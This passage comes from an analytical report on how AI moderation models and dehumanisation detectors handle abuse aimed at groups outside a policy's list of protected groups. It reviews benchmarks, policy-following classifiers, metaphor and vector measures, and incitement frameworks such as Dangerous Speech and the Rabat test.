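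Adding a line that listed the protected groups produced exclusion by definition without any training. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 sentences that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition".

With the definition, Hy4's excess was 6.7 points for both immigrants and women, and by the formula, two groups with the same excess have the same number of misses. Hy4 missed 27 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, so it must have missed about 27 about immigrants, or 8%. It still flagged the other 92%, though the definition doesn't name immigrants, possibly because it usually treated them as covered by national origin. The list has no category that close to artists, so a definition might exclude them much more often.

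Naming sex in the definition did not close the gap for women. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The models' explanations suggest that the list made little difference because they read some attacks on women as personal rather than aimed at a group. For 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women in the first test, it called the sentence personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. For example, it classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, and the same sentence about trans people as hate. Even with the definition in its prompt, DeepSeek classed a threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, but classed the same threat as hate for each of the other six groups.

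These explanations may not reflect what caused the decisions. If they do, they suggest that the membership policy could also miss abuse, because it drops the list but still requires an attack on people as members of a group. According to the models' explanations, abuse of women did not meet this requirement. Some of Hy4's explanations for missing abuse of immigrants described it as political opinion, and attacks on party supporters or landlords would be even easier to dismiss as political opinion.

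In the test without a definition, all four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, 24 of which abuse individuals or non-protected targets. If the models had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared only about 2.7 errors, so they evidently apply a broader standard of hate than the benchmark does. The models detected the abuse in these 24 sentences. If a closed list made them stop flagging the sentences, the reason would be that the definition excludes those targets, not that detection fails to transfer to them.

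This doesn't mean that the models recognise most abuse of unlisted groups. *HATECHECK* has 62 such sentences, and at most 24 are among the errors that all four models made. So at least one model labelled each of the other 38 or more non-hateful, with no list in its prompt. Wang and Song also tested the definition only on sentences about the seven protected groups, so they did not measure whether the definition would stop a model from flagging abuse of artists.

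Template sentences are short and mostly explicit, unlike many real posts. All four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested them only in English. The models also differed widely. Changing the group's name changed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4 but only 0.9% for MiniMax, so the results are a poor guide to how Claude, GPT or Gemini would behave.

### Abuse that models flag against the written rule

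Older and smaller models often flag abuse that their prompt tells them to allow. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, ran *HATECHECK* through Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with each of seven definitions. Three of the definitions require a protected target, but Llama still classed many of the 62 sentences that abuse unlisted groups as hate: 53% under a basic definition, 71% under one modelled on Meta's policy and 74% under one modelled on the Croatian criminal code. It classed 28 of the 62 as hate under all seven definitions.

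A platform that gave Llama a Meta-style rule would have removed a lot of abuse that the rule allows. The platform could not have detected this from Llama's overall accuracy, which stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 whatever the definition. Some unlisted groups would have benefited by accident, but they could lose that protection if the platform switched to a model that follows the definition more closely, even if the policy stayed the same.

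Barreto and colleagues compared two policies much like the ones above. The narrow policy removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people based on protected characteristics. The broad one removes anything disrespectful "toward any person or group, regardless of intent". They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 500 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They first ran each model without a policy, then counted how often adding a policy reversed the decisions that conflicted with it.

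Although the narrow policy prompt told the models to allow merely offensive tweets, Llama still removed 33% of those it had originally removed, and Mistral still removed 18%.

The published percentages imply that the broad policy made Llama remove 24 of the 28 hateful or offensive tweets it had first allowed, and made Mistral remove 13 of 14. The overall reversal rates, 48% for Llama and 58% for Mistral, understate this effect because they also count harmless tweets, which the study's own labelling scheme keeps up under both policies. The broad policy also made Llama remove 37 of the 99 harmless tweets it had first allowed, perhaps because the prompt ends with "When in doubt, remove".

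Widening the rule changed the models' decisions more reliably than narrowing it did, though the numbers are small. The experiment also has a flaw, because the baseline prompt printed in the paper calls every post a "health claim", which may have affected the first decisions. The tweets aren't sorted by target, so the results don't show how either policy would treat tweets about artists or drug users.

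### Adding a list of attributes to a definition

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher examined the list more directly. They broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the possible consequences and which attributes count. Then they wrote new definitions by combining these elements in fixed wording, so that adding one changed nothing else in the definition.

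Melis and colleagues' base definition covers malevolent content about a group or a person that is motivated by an inherent characteristic the group's members are thought to share. A longer version adds a list of such characteristics. They tested the definitions with three small language models on 3,901 texts from each of three datasets: *HATECHECK*, a set of posts that people had written to fool classifiers, and a set of real social media posts.

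The table shows the change in macro F1, in points out of 100, from adding the list to the best version of the base definition for each model and dataset.

| Model | *HATECHECK* | Written to fool classifiers | Real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The scores rose in three cases and fell in six, by about a third of a point on average. That fall may mean nothing, because the starting definition had scored best of several on the same data, probably partly by luck. Other elements of the definition mattered more. For example, telling Mistral that hate can be implicit raised its *HATECHECK* score by almost four points when the definition already included the list.

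The experiment compared two open definitions, one with examples and one without, so it does not show that lists are harmless. Its list names social status and health conditions as well as race, religion and gender, which explicitly covers poor people and arguably covers drug users. The list also ends with "or other characteristics", so it excludes nobody. The base definition is narrower than the membership policy, because a model might not treat being an artist as an inherent characteristic.

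The datasets would also have hidden most of the attacks that a closed list causes a model to miss. The 62 sentences that abuse unlisted groups make up about 1.6% of the texts in *HATECHECK* and are labelled non-hateful, so a model's score would have gone up if a closed list had stopped it from flagging them. Melis and colleagues broke down errors by type of sentence only for *HATECHECK*, so the results for the other two datasets don't show what happened to unlisted targets. Measuring the effect of a closed list would take a few hundred attacks on unlisted groups, labelled as violations, and two prompts that differ only in whether the list is closed.

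Melis and colleagues advise against making protected groups the defining factor, because such a definition depends on who counts as protected, which varies with culture and law. They prefer to describe how an attack works and treat the list of groups as optional. Their argument is about clarity, and their scores are not evidence for or against it.

### Models trained to follow a supplied policy

The models in these tests are general-purpose, and what they learned in earlier training can override a prompt. Some developers now train models to apply whatever policy the user supplies. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such models that anyone can download and run. Each takes a policy and a text and produces a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts them with "prebaked" safety models such as Llama Guard, which have built-in definitions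 of unsafe content.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it when its decisions matched human experts'. The results below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

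| Model | Right under all policies at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

The first column uses a strict measure, so its low scores are less alarming than they look. The model receives several policies together, and a text counts as correct only if the model judges it correctly under every policy. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 47%. Training on policies added about 14 points to the larger model's score.

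ToxicChat, a set of messages that users sent to a chatbot, comes closest to testing an unfamiliar policy, because OpenAI wrote a short prompt for it by hand. The policy training made less difference there. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slower and more expensive to run. None of the three tests separates listed from unlisted targets. The figures are a year old, and general models have improved a lot since.

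In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, that they trained on contradictory policies. They wrote hate policies ranging from permissive to strict, then made near-copies that differed in a detail, such as moving one class of people from protected to unprotected, which is the change at issue here. The same post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another. A model can't get both labels right by learning what hate usually looks like, so it has to use the text of the policy.

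The tests of CoPE used posts and policy variations that had been kept out of its training. Its F1 for hate speech was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size to CoPE. On Ethos, a public dataset with its own labelling rules, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84. For harassment, the category where many systems put abuse of unlisted groups, CoPE scored only 0.73, and GPT-4o scored 0.30 because it caught 17% of violations.

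Chakrabarti and colleagues made all the policies by varying a few originals, so the held-out policies had new details but were closely related to the ones in training. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 produced most of the labels, and people checked mainly the cases where two wordings of a policy led to different labels. The method needs policies clear enough for independent readers to reach nearly the same labels, and the membership policy might not be clear enough because of sentences like the one about landlords. The single F1 for hate covers many kinds of policy change, so it doesn't show how often CoPE stops or starts flagging abuse when one group leaves or joins the list.

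A good test for that already exists for images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test safety models under one fixed policy, and proposes testing them on unseen policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes the policy so that the correct decision flips. A similar test could pair "Artists are parasites" with each of the two sample policies and count a success only when the model allows the sentence under the first and removes it under the second. A model that removed everything would make the correct decision half the time but get no pairs right.

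This approach may fail in some cases. According to *LPG* (2026), which introduces another policy-following model, some existing ones keep the same verdict when the rule a text breaks has changed, because they react to the content rather than the rule.

A configurable system also does not necessarily let users redefine hate. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a service that lets users switch categories of unsafe content on or off and adjust the threshold with every request. A platform can use it to act on violence but not on sexual content. However, switching on a hate category doesn't change who counts as a target within it.

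### Exceptions learned from mistakes

Even a model that follows its policy closely needs guidance on cases the policy doesn't settle, such as quoted insults or harsh criticism. Written exceptions can help, but they can also lead the model to miss abuse. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, it misclassified 23% of misleading harmless sentences, compared with 35% without any definition. However, it missed 29% of hate speech with disguised spelling, up from 21%. An exception for ideas and opinions could also excuse abuse of political groups.

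*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) introduces LEDGER, a method that learns such exceptions from errors. LEDGER leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a separate list of 10 or 11 rules to the prompt. First, the moderating model labels a few hundred posts using only the policy. A stronger model then studies the mistakes and writes two kinds of rules, exceptions and violations, each with a note on when it doesn't apply. The moderating model labels the posts again, checking the exceptions first and citing the rules it used. Software counts how many mistakes each rule fixed and how many it caused. LEDGER keeps the reliable rules, rewrites most of the others and deletes the useless ones.

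A rule written only to fix mistakes often matches posts that the model already classified correctly, so it is important to count the correct decisions that the rule changes to wrong ones. On 500 new posts from HateXplain, the learned rules fixed 79 mistakes and introduced 37. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the moderating model, macro F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.684. The share of non-hateful posts mentioning protected groups that the model wrongly labelled as hate fell from 41% to 17%. The same rules raised macro F1 by 0.07 for Gemma 4 and 0.15 for GLM-5.2, two models that were not used to write them.

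On a second collection, in which much of the bias is implied, macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.737. But the share of posts mentioning protected groups that were wrongly flagged as hate also rose, from 7% to 19%. That is an increase of only three posts out of 27. Still, the bare policy had mostly missed hate in this collection, so LEDGER wrote more violation rules than exceptions.

For unlisted targets, the learned rules have the same limits as the policy, but spell them out in more detail. HateXplain's policy classifies posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The learned rule on dehumanisation counts comparisons to animals or filth as hate speech only when they are about "a protected demographic group". Another rule classifies insults and wishes of violent harm against "an individual, public figure, or political group" as offensive. No learned rule clearly fits "Artists are parasites", so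 the model would fall back on the official policy, which also classifies it as offensive. A platform that removed only hate speech would leave up both that post and one wishing death on a party's supporters.

An advantage of LEDGER is that staff can see the exclusion in a short rule and edit it. Deleting "protected demographic" from the dehumanisation rule would extend it to artists, landlords and everyone else. But if the training labels still reserved hate speech for protected groups, every attack on artists that the new wording caught would count as a mistake, and LEDGER would probably narrow the rule again in the next round. Badhe and Tiwari suggest that an organisation can lock rules against automatic edits. Locking this one would preserve the wider wording, but the model's measured accuracy would still fall each time it caught such an attack, until someone changed the labels.

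## Detecting dehumanising language without naming the group

A detector would be category-free if it followed LEDGER's rule on dehumanisation with the words "protected demographic" removed, meaning its decision would not depend on whether the target belongs to a listed group.

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, had a language model write a specification of hateful rhetoric that separates the target group from the hateful expression, with a slot for each. Protected characteristics appear only in the first slot. The second includes dehumanisation, described as comparing a group to animals, disease or existential threats. But the specification also defines a hateful expression as language about a "target group", and a target group as one with a protected characteristic. Extending it to an unprotected group, such as artists, would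 require rewriting those definitions as well as the first slot.

### The signs of dehumanisation

The examples of dehumanisation in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) come from mass violence, such as Hutus calling Tutsis snakes and cockroaches during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but the essay's definition applies to any group.

The standard psychological account, from a 2006 review by Nick Haslam, distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. The animalistic form, such as calling drug users vermin, denies people the traits that supposedly separate humans from animals, including reason, self-restraint and morality. The mechanistic form, such as calling warehouse workers spare parts, denies people warmth, emotion and individuality, and treats them as objects or machines.

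In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) used this research to choose four signs of dehumanising language that software can measure. The examples in the table are invented.

| Sign | Example | What the software measures |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative evaluation | "Landlords are cruel and worthless" | How unpleasant the words around the group's name are |
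| Denial of agency | "Drug users just wait for handouts" | Whether verbs give the group control, as "searched" does and "waited" doesn't |
| Moral disgust | "Politicians are disgusting perverts" | How close the name is to words such as "disgust" and "sin" |
| Vermin metaphor | "Artists are rats" | How close the name is to words such as "rats" and "cockroaches" |

Agency here includes the ability to feel and think as well as to act, so someone who posts that addicts feel no pain is also denying their agency.

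*A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) counts a text as dehumanising if it shows at least one of five signs: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust, animal metaphors or objectification. These signs are not equally good evidence. "Landlords are greedy and cruel" could count because it is a negative evaluation, even though greed and cruelty are human faults. A platform that wants to find speech presenting people as less than human needs to look for more than negative evaluation.

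Psychologists also describe stereotypes by two qualities, warmth and competence. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) gives homeless people as an example of a group often seen as lacking both. Most platforms' lists of protected characteristics don't cover homeless people, so the lists are a poor guide to whom people regard as less than human.

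### Measuring a group's distance from vermin

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested their framework on how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people between 1986 and 2015. The vermin measure works as follows:

1. A program called word2vec reads the newspaper and gives each word a vector, a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers made a separate set for each year.
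2. They averaged the vectors for "gay" and "gays", weighted by frequency, to get one vector g for the label.
3. They averaged the vectors for "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches", "bedbugs" and similar words to get a vermin vector v. They left out "mouse" because the newspaper used it more often in other senses.
4. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

cos(g, v) = (g · v) / (‖g‖ × ‖v‖)

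The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have many numbers, but this example uses two. If v is (4, 3) and g is (3, 4), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For a group whose vector is (0, 5), the similarity to v is 15 / 25 = 0.60. Doubling a vector doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on direction.

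Over the thirty years, LGBTQ labels as a whole moved away from the concepts of both vermin and disgust. "Homosexual" was closer to both than "gay", and the distance between "homosexual" and vermin did not change significantly.

No *Times* writer directly compared LGBTQ people to vermin. Of nearly 94,000 paragraphs, only three mentioned vermin explicitly, all to criticise the comparison. The measure therefore reflects indirect associations, such as verbs that writers use for both LGBTQ people and vermin. It is useful for studying a newspaper but much less useful for moderation, because it describes a year of text and can't be used to identify an offending sentence.

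Mendelsohn and colleagues also applied the vermin vector to single paragraphs. They asked three crowd workers about each of the paragraphs nearest to and furthest from it. The workers judged the nearest paragraphs to portray gay people as significantly more vermin-like. The disgust measure also matched the workers' judgements, but they saw no significant difference between the paragraphs that scored highest and lowest on the agency measure. Perhaps neither the workers nor the software could reliably judge whether a writer thinks other people can control their own lives.

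The vermin vector isn't tied to a particular group, so a researcher could replace "gay" with "landlords" and repeat the calculation. But she would have to choose the group's name in advance and find plenty of text containing it. Comparing labels would also miss a post saying only that "they" are infesting the neighbourhood.

### Finding metaphors in single posts

*When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) uses a method that does not depend on a group being named. It scores tweets about immigration for seven kinds of metaphor: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war.

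The score has two parts. First, a language model lists the metaphorical words in a tweet and assigns each to one of the seven concepts. The score for a concept is

word score = number of metaphors / ln(number of words + 1)

By this formula, "Artists are parasites" and "Landlords are parasites" both score 1 / ln 4, or 0.72, for the parasite concept. "Tapeworms are parasites" should score 0, because the word is literal there.

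Second, another model turns the whole tweet into a vector and compares it, again by cosine similarity, with short sentences such as "they flood in" and "they hunt them down". Mendelsohn and Budak wrote 104 of these sentences. They had first tried using only the name of each concept, but comparing tweets with "water" gave too much weight to literal uses, such as migrants crossing the sea. The final score is the sum of the two parts.

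To test the method, Mendelsohn and Budak had about eight crowd workers judge each of 1,600 tweets. The workers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers reached 0.67 when they judged a trial set of 80 tweets.

Because workers disagreed about which tweets were metaphorical, the researchers tested the method at several cutoffs for the share of workers who had to call a tweet metaphorical. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method scores a random metaphorical tweet above a random non-metaphorical one. Guessing gives 0.5. With GPT-4o as the language model, the AUC was 0.73 at a 30% cutoff and 0.85 at a 70% cutoff, so the method does better on metaphors that most people notice. Sentence vectors alone reached only 0.63 at the 30% cutoff, so much of the method's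 performance comes from the language model.

They then scored 400,000 American tweets from 2018 and 2019. Conservatives used all seven kinds of metaphor more than liberals did, but strong liberals used animal, vermin and parasite metaphors more than moderate liberals did. Some liberals used the metaphors against their opponents, as in a tweet that called Melania Trump a "tick" and a "blood sucker". The method detected this use too because it scores metaphors regardless of which group they target.

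That result is encouraging for detecting dehumanising language about unlisted groups, but every tweet in the collection contained a word about immigration. The accuracy figures may not hold for posts about rent or the arts, where people use other metaphors and use the same ones differently.

### A scale from support to genocide

A metaphor score doesn't measure how serious a post is. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) place comments on a single hate speech scale with eight theoretical levels.

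| Level | Kind of speech |
|---|---|
| 5 | Support for killing all or much of a group |
| 4 | Threats or support of violence |
| 3 | Dehumanisation, such as comparison to an animal, insect or disease |
| 2 | Hostility, such as slurs and insults |
| 1 | Bias |
| 0 | Neutral |
| −1 | Replies that oppose hate speech |
| −2 | Support for a group |

Annotators did not choose a level directly. They answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as respect, insult, dehumanisation and violence. A statistical model then combined the answers into one score:

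ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

On the left, p_k is the probability that an annotator gives answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability that they give the next milder answer. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the score the researchers want. The question's difficulty is δ, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect because fewer comments justify a yes. The annotator's reluctance to give harsh answers is α, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k.

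Suppose a comment has θ = 2, the question has δ = 1 and τ_k is 0. An annotator with α = 0 has log-odds of 1, so she is about 2.7 times as likely to give the harsher answer as the milder one. A more reluctant annotator with α = 1 is equally likely to give either. The difference in α can account for their disagreement, so the comment still gets one score.

Kennedy and colleagues collected answers from 11,143 people on 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, then trained a language model to predict the scores derived from those answers. Its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.84. Jigsaw's toxicity score correlated at 0.66 and its identity attack score at 0.42, though Jigsaw's models were at a disadvantage because they weren't trained on these comments.

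No group appears in the formula, but the scale still depends on protected groups because the definitions of levels 1 to 5 all refer to one. "Artists are parasites" fits the wording of level 3 except for its target. The comments also came mostly from a search for text about identity groups, since Kennedy and colleagues deliberately took fewer comments that seemed to mention no such group.

A platform could ask annotators the dehumanisation question about a post on landlords. But the value of δ for that question comes from comments largely about race, religion and similar traits. If annotators are less likely to say that a post dehumanises landlords, the scale will rate it as milder than an equally dehumanising post about Muslims. Correcting this would require recalibrating the scale with posts about unlisted groups.

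### Language models as judges

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) put the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overall, all nine were more likely to give harsh answers than the median human annotator. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, however, the models were generally less likely to give harsh answers than their other answers predicted. On whether a comment was hate speech, all nine were more likely to do so than predicted.

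Sachdeva and Boudol's explanation is that models read the severe questions literally and use the label "hate speech" broadly. If so, a platform that replaces "Is this hate speech?" with "Does this dehumanise anyone?" will remove the protected list from the prompt but may miss posts that treat landlords as vermin without using the word. A prompt that describes signs of dehumanisation, including indirect ones, might help the model catch more of these posts.

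When models answered the dehumanisation question by choosing from five degrees of agreement, the degrees didn't follow a consistent order of severity, so a yes-or-no answer is probably safer than a threshold at "strongly agree".

To test whether the target affected the answers, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term β to the formula:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

β is a model's extra reluctance when a comment targets a particular group, and it should be 0 if the target makes no difference. For nine models and 14 groups there are 126 values of β, and 82 were significantly different from 0. Every model gave harsh answers more readily for comments about Muslims. Most were more reluctant for comments about gay people.

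These β values compare models with human annotators, who have biases of their own. If the annotators were too lenient about attacks on Muslims, an unbiased model would look too ready to flag them. All 14 groups are defined by gender, race, religion or sexuality, so there is no β for artists or drug users.

*Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei et al., 2025) tested how well versions of Claude, GPT, Mistral and Qwen detect dehumanisation. Only Claude had an F1 above 0.80, and only in its best configuration. Scores fell when the models had to separate dehumanisation from related abuse such as derogation. The models also flagged dehumanisation too often for some groups, such as gay men, and too rarely for others, such as refugees.

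For gay men, this is the opposite of what Sachdeva and Boudol found. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different models and β covers all ten questions. But a platform can't correct the error with a fixed adjustment for each target group, because the direction of the error may change when the platform switches models or rewrites its question.

Tests of broader abuse show similar gaps between target groups. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy at detecting toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the model and the target group. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on hate speech and found an average AUC of 0.69 for LGBTQ targets and 0.57 for women. Detection still varies by target group when the prompt leaves out the list of protected groups.

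### Hiding or swapping the group's name

A group's name can't affect a score if the model never receives it. In *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) masked mentions of immigrants and used the language model BERT to estimate how likely words for animals, vermin or floods were to fill the gap. In "___ are pouring across the border", for example, "water" would be fairly likely. They found that in recent decades Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use such metaphors.

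Mendelsohn and colleagues had to remove group names for a similar reason. Their dictionary rated words for pleasantness from 0 to 1, with "person" at 0.65, "gay" at 0.39 and "homosexual" at 0.33. When they used these ratings, paragraphs about LGBTQ people scored as significantly more negative than paragraphs about Americans. The difference disappeared when they removed the ratings, so it had come from the names themselves.

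Another approach keeps the names but trains the model to give them no weight. Calabrese and colleagues generated about 364,000 artificial posts in which each derogatory phrase occurs equally often with every target, listed or unlisted. They trained a model to mark threats. After training on real posts, it scored 74 out of 100 on real posts but only 57 on artificial ones. After training on artificial posts, it scored 76 on artificial posts and 73 on real ones. Breaking the link between phrase and target therefore lowered the score on real posts by only one point. The experiment covered threats, which are easier to recognise than dehumanising comparisons, so the gain may be smaller for phrases such as "are parasites".

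Swapping one group's name for another in a text can test a finished detector. Wang and Song did this, but they tested for hate in general and used only protected groups. According to some of their models' explanations, an attack on women counted as hate only if it included dehumanisation, a slur or incitement, but attacks on other groups did not have to meet this requirement.

A platform could run a simple version of this test on unlisted groups by replacing each group's name with "these people". Unlike deleting the name, this preserves the information that the post is about people, which is necessary according to the domain-adaptation bound. If a detector's score changes after the replacement, the name was affecting the score.

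A detector that ignores the target completely will misclassify some posts. A parent who calls toddlers little monkeys is being affectionate, while a stranger who says the same of Black children is repeating an old racist comparison. With the target hidden, the two posts are identical. If the target is named with a slur, hiding that word also hides the abuse. A category-free detector is therefore better as an addition to one that uses group information than as a replacement for it.

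### Floods, quotations and landlords

A detector has to work out what a metaphor describes, because many metaphors, such as "debt is a cancer" and "a flood of complaints", are about things and dehumanise nobody. Some metaphors for people are also so common that writers hardly notice them. Mendelsohn and Budak point out that even writers who support immigration refer to "waves" of migrants. A platform would do better to give "wave" much less weight than "cockroach", since treating them alike would flag a lot of ordinary journalism.

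Quoted language is harder to assess. When crowd workers judged the *New York Times* paragraphs, the most and least dehumanising ones differed most in the views of people mentioned in the text and least in the writer's own views. One article quoted a critic who called the "equating of gay men to vermin" appalling, and a measure of closeness to vermin would score the critic's words as dehumanising. Mendelsohn and Budak found the same problem in liberal tweets that repeated politicians' talk of "rats" in order to condemn it, or complained that the authorities "cage them like animals". A language model can also be asked whether the writer endorses the comparison, but neither study tested this.

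Someone who writes "Landlords are parasites" endorses the comparison, but there is still a good case for leaving the post up. "Parasite" has an old economic sense, someone who lives off other people's work, so the sentence can be a short argument about rent. Landlords also choose their role, and they have power over their tenants, so a rule against the word would mostly restrict the weaker side of a political dispute.

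The evidence that such metaphors cause harm is also mixed. Mendelsohn and Budak cite one experiment in which animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration and another in which animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration policies, perhaps because readers noticed the extreme language and resisted it.

However, the kulaks also owned property, and their enemies accused them of living off others. Lenin called them "leeches" in the same economic sense. A single post rarely shows whether such a word is part of a fair argument or is helping to prepare persecution.

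A platform can detect dehumanising posts without removing them. It can leave a flagged post up and count it, or send it to a moderator only if it also contains a call to violence. Mistakes then do much less harm. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 posts, 600 of them correctly. Removing them all would delete 400 posts that broke no rule. If the platform only wants to know how much dehumanising speech there is, it can check a sample of the flagged posts, find that 60% were flagged correctly, and adjust its estimate.

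Critics of moderation can fairly object that a company that records who calls landlords parasites is keeping a file on political opinions. The company can address this by storing totals without account names. Critics can also fairly object that the company could start removing the posts by changing one setting. This is harder to answer because the company controls the setting.

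## Detecting incitement against any group

A platform that removes dehumanising posts only when they also call for violence has to detect incitement, which depends less on a list of groups than detecting hate does. Definitions of hate have to separate it from ordinary dislike, and most do so based on why the writer attacks people, which brings in race, religion and the other protected characteristics. Incitement is instead defined by what the audience may do next. If a post moves a crowd to burn down a house, the harm is the same whether the owner is a Hindu, a landlord or a suspected drug dealer.

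This argument works best for physical violence. Incitement also includes urging hostility or discrimination, and for these the target matters. "Keep them out of government" calls for discrimination when it is about an ethnic group, but is an election slogan when it is about a party. A rule against inciting hostility towards any group would forbid most political campaigning, so a definition that drops the list of protected groups has to cover fewer kinds of harm.

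### The Dangerous Speech framework

Susan Benesch founded the Dangerous Speech Project after noticing that very similar rhetoric had preceded mass violence in different countries. The Project defines dangerous speech as any expression that can raise the risk of its audience committing or condoning violence against members of another group. Violence here means bodily harm, so a call to sack or shun people doesn't count. The definition includes condoning because few people take part in mass violence, while many more approve of it.

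*Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide*, from the Dangerous Speech Project, defines a group without a list of characteristics, requiring only that the target differ from the audience in a way that matters to the audience. The difference is often race, religion or class, but it can be occupation, and the guide gives journalists as an example. People who merely live in the same place or attend the same school are not a group. Artists would count wherever the audience sees them as a separate group.

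An analyst using the framework asks whether the message, audience, context, speaker and medium each make the speech more dangerous, then makes an informed guess about where the speech belongs on a scale of danger. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary, so an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous even though its speaker has no influence.

The Project has found five recurring patterns in dangerous messages, which it calls hallmarks. The examples in the table are invented, and their target is a group that is not on the lists of protected groups.

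| Hallmark | Example |
|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | "Landlords are parasites" |
| Accusation in a mirror | "Landlords are hiring thugs to burn us out by winter" |
| Threat to the group's integrity or purity | "Landlords are rotting this town from within" |
| Attack on women and girls | "Landlords prey on our daughters" |
| Questioning loyalty | "Anyone who pays rent on time is a traitor" |

Accusation in a mirror means accusing a group of planning the violence that the speaker wants to commit against it. The name comes from a propaganda manual found in Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. In November 1992 the Rwandan politician Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that their enemies "only want to exterminate us". Dehumanisation can make violence seem acceptable, but a claim like this makes it seem necessary as self-defence. Speakers have made similar claims about unlisted groups. The guide quotes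 a Bolshevik leader who told party organisers to beat down the kulaks because "it's them or us".

A detector built to find dehumanising language would miss much of this, since only one of the five hallmarks requires such language. A message with the last hallmark may not even mention the target group. Dehumanisation is not sufficient either, because an audience may ignore a message with any of the hallmarks.

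Dangerous speech can also create the group it targets. According to the guide, mobs in India had lynched 33 people since 2017 after false rumours about roving child traffickers. The victims were falsely accused of kidnapping, and no list of protected characteristics covers people suspected of that crime.

The Project opposes censorship and does not intend the framework as a rule for removing posts. It recommends answering dangerous speech and teaching audiences to recognise it. A platform that used the framework to delete posts would be acting on guesses about risk, and the Project accepts that it is usually impossible to prove that a particular speech caused violence.

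### The six parts of the Rabat test

Criminal law needs a stricter test. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012) proposes six criteria, all of which speech must meet to be a crime. It came out of workshops held by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) on the incitement to national, racial or religious hatred covered by Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to the one-page summary *Threshold test* (2022), the bar is high because limits on free expression must remain an exception.

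UN guidance reproduced by the Carter Center lists the six factors as context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent and magnitude, and the likelihood of action against the target group, including how soon it might happen. They partly overlap with the five elements of dangerous speech. The table shows where the information on each factor would have to come from.

| Question | Rabat test | Dangerous Speech framework | Source of the answer |
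|---|---|---|---|
| What does the message express? | Content and form | Message | The post |
| How influential is the speaker? | Speaker | Speaker | Account data, and local knowledge of influence offline |
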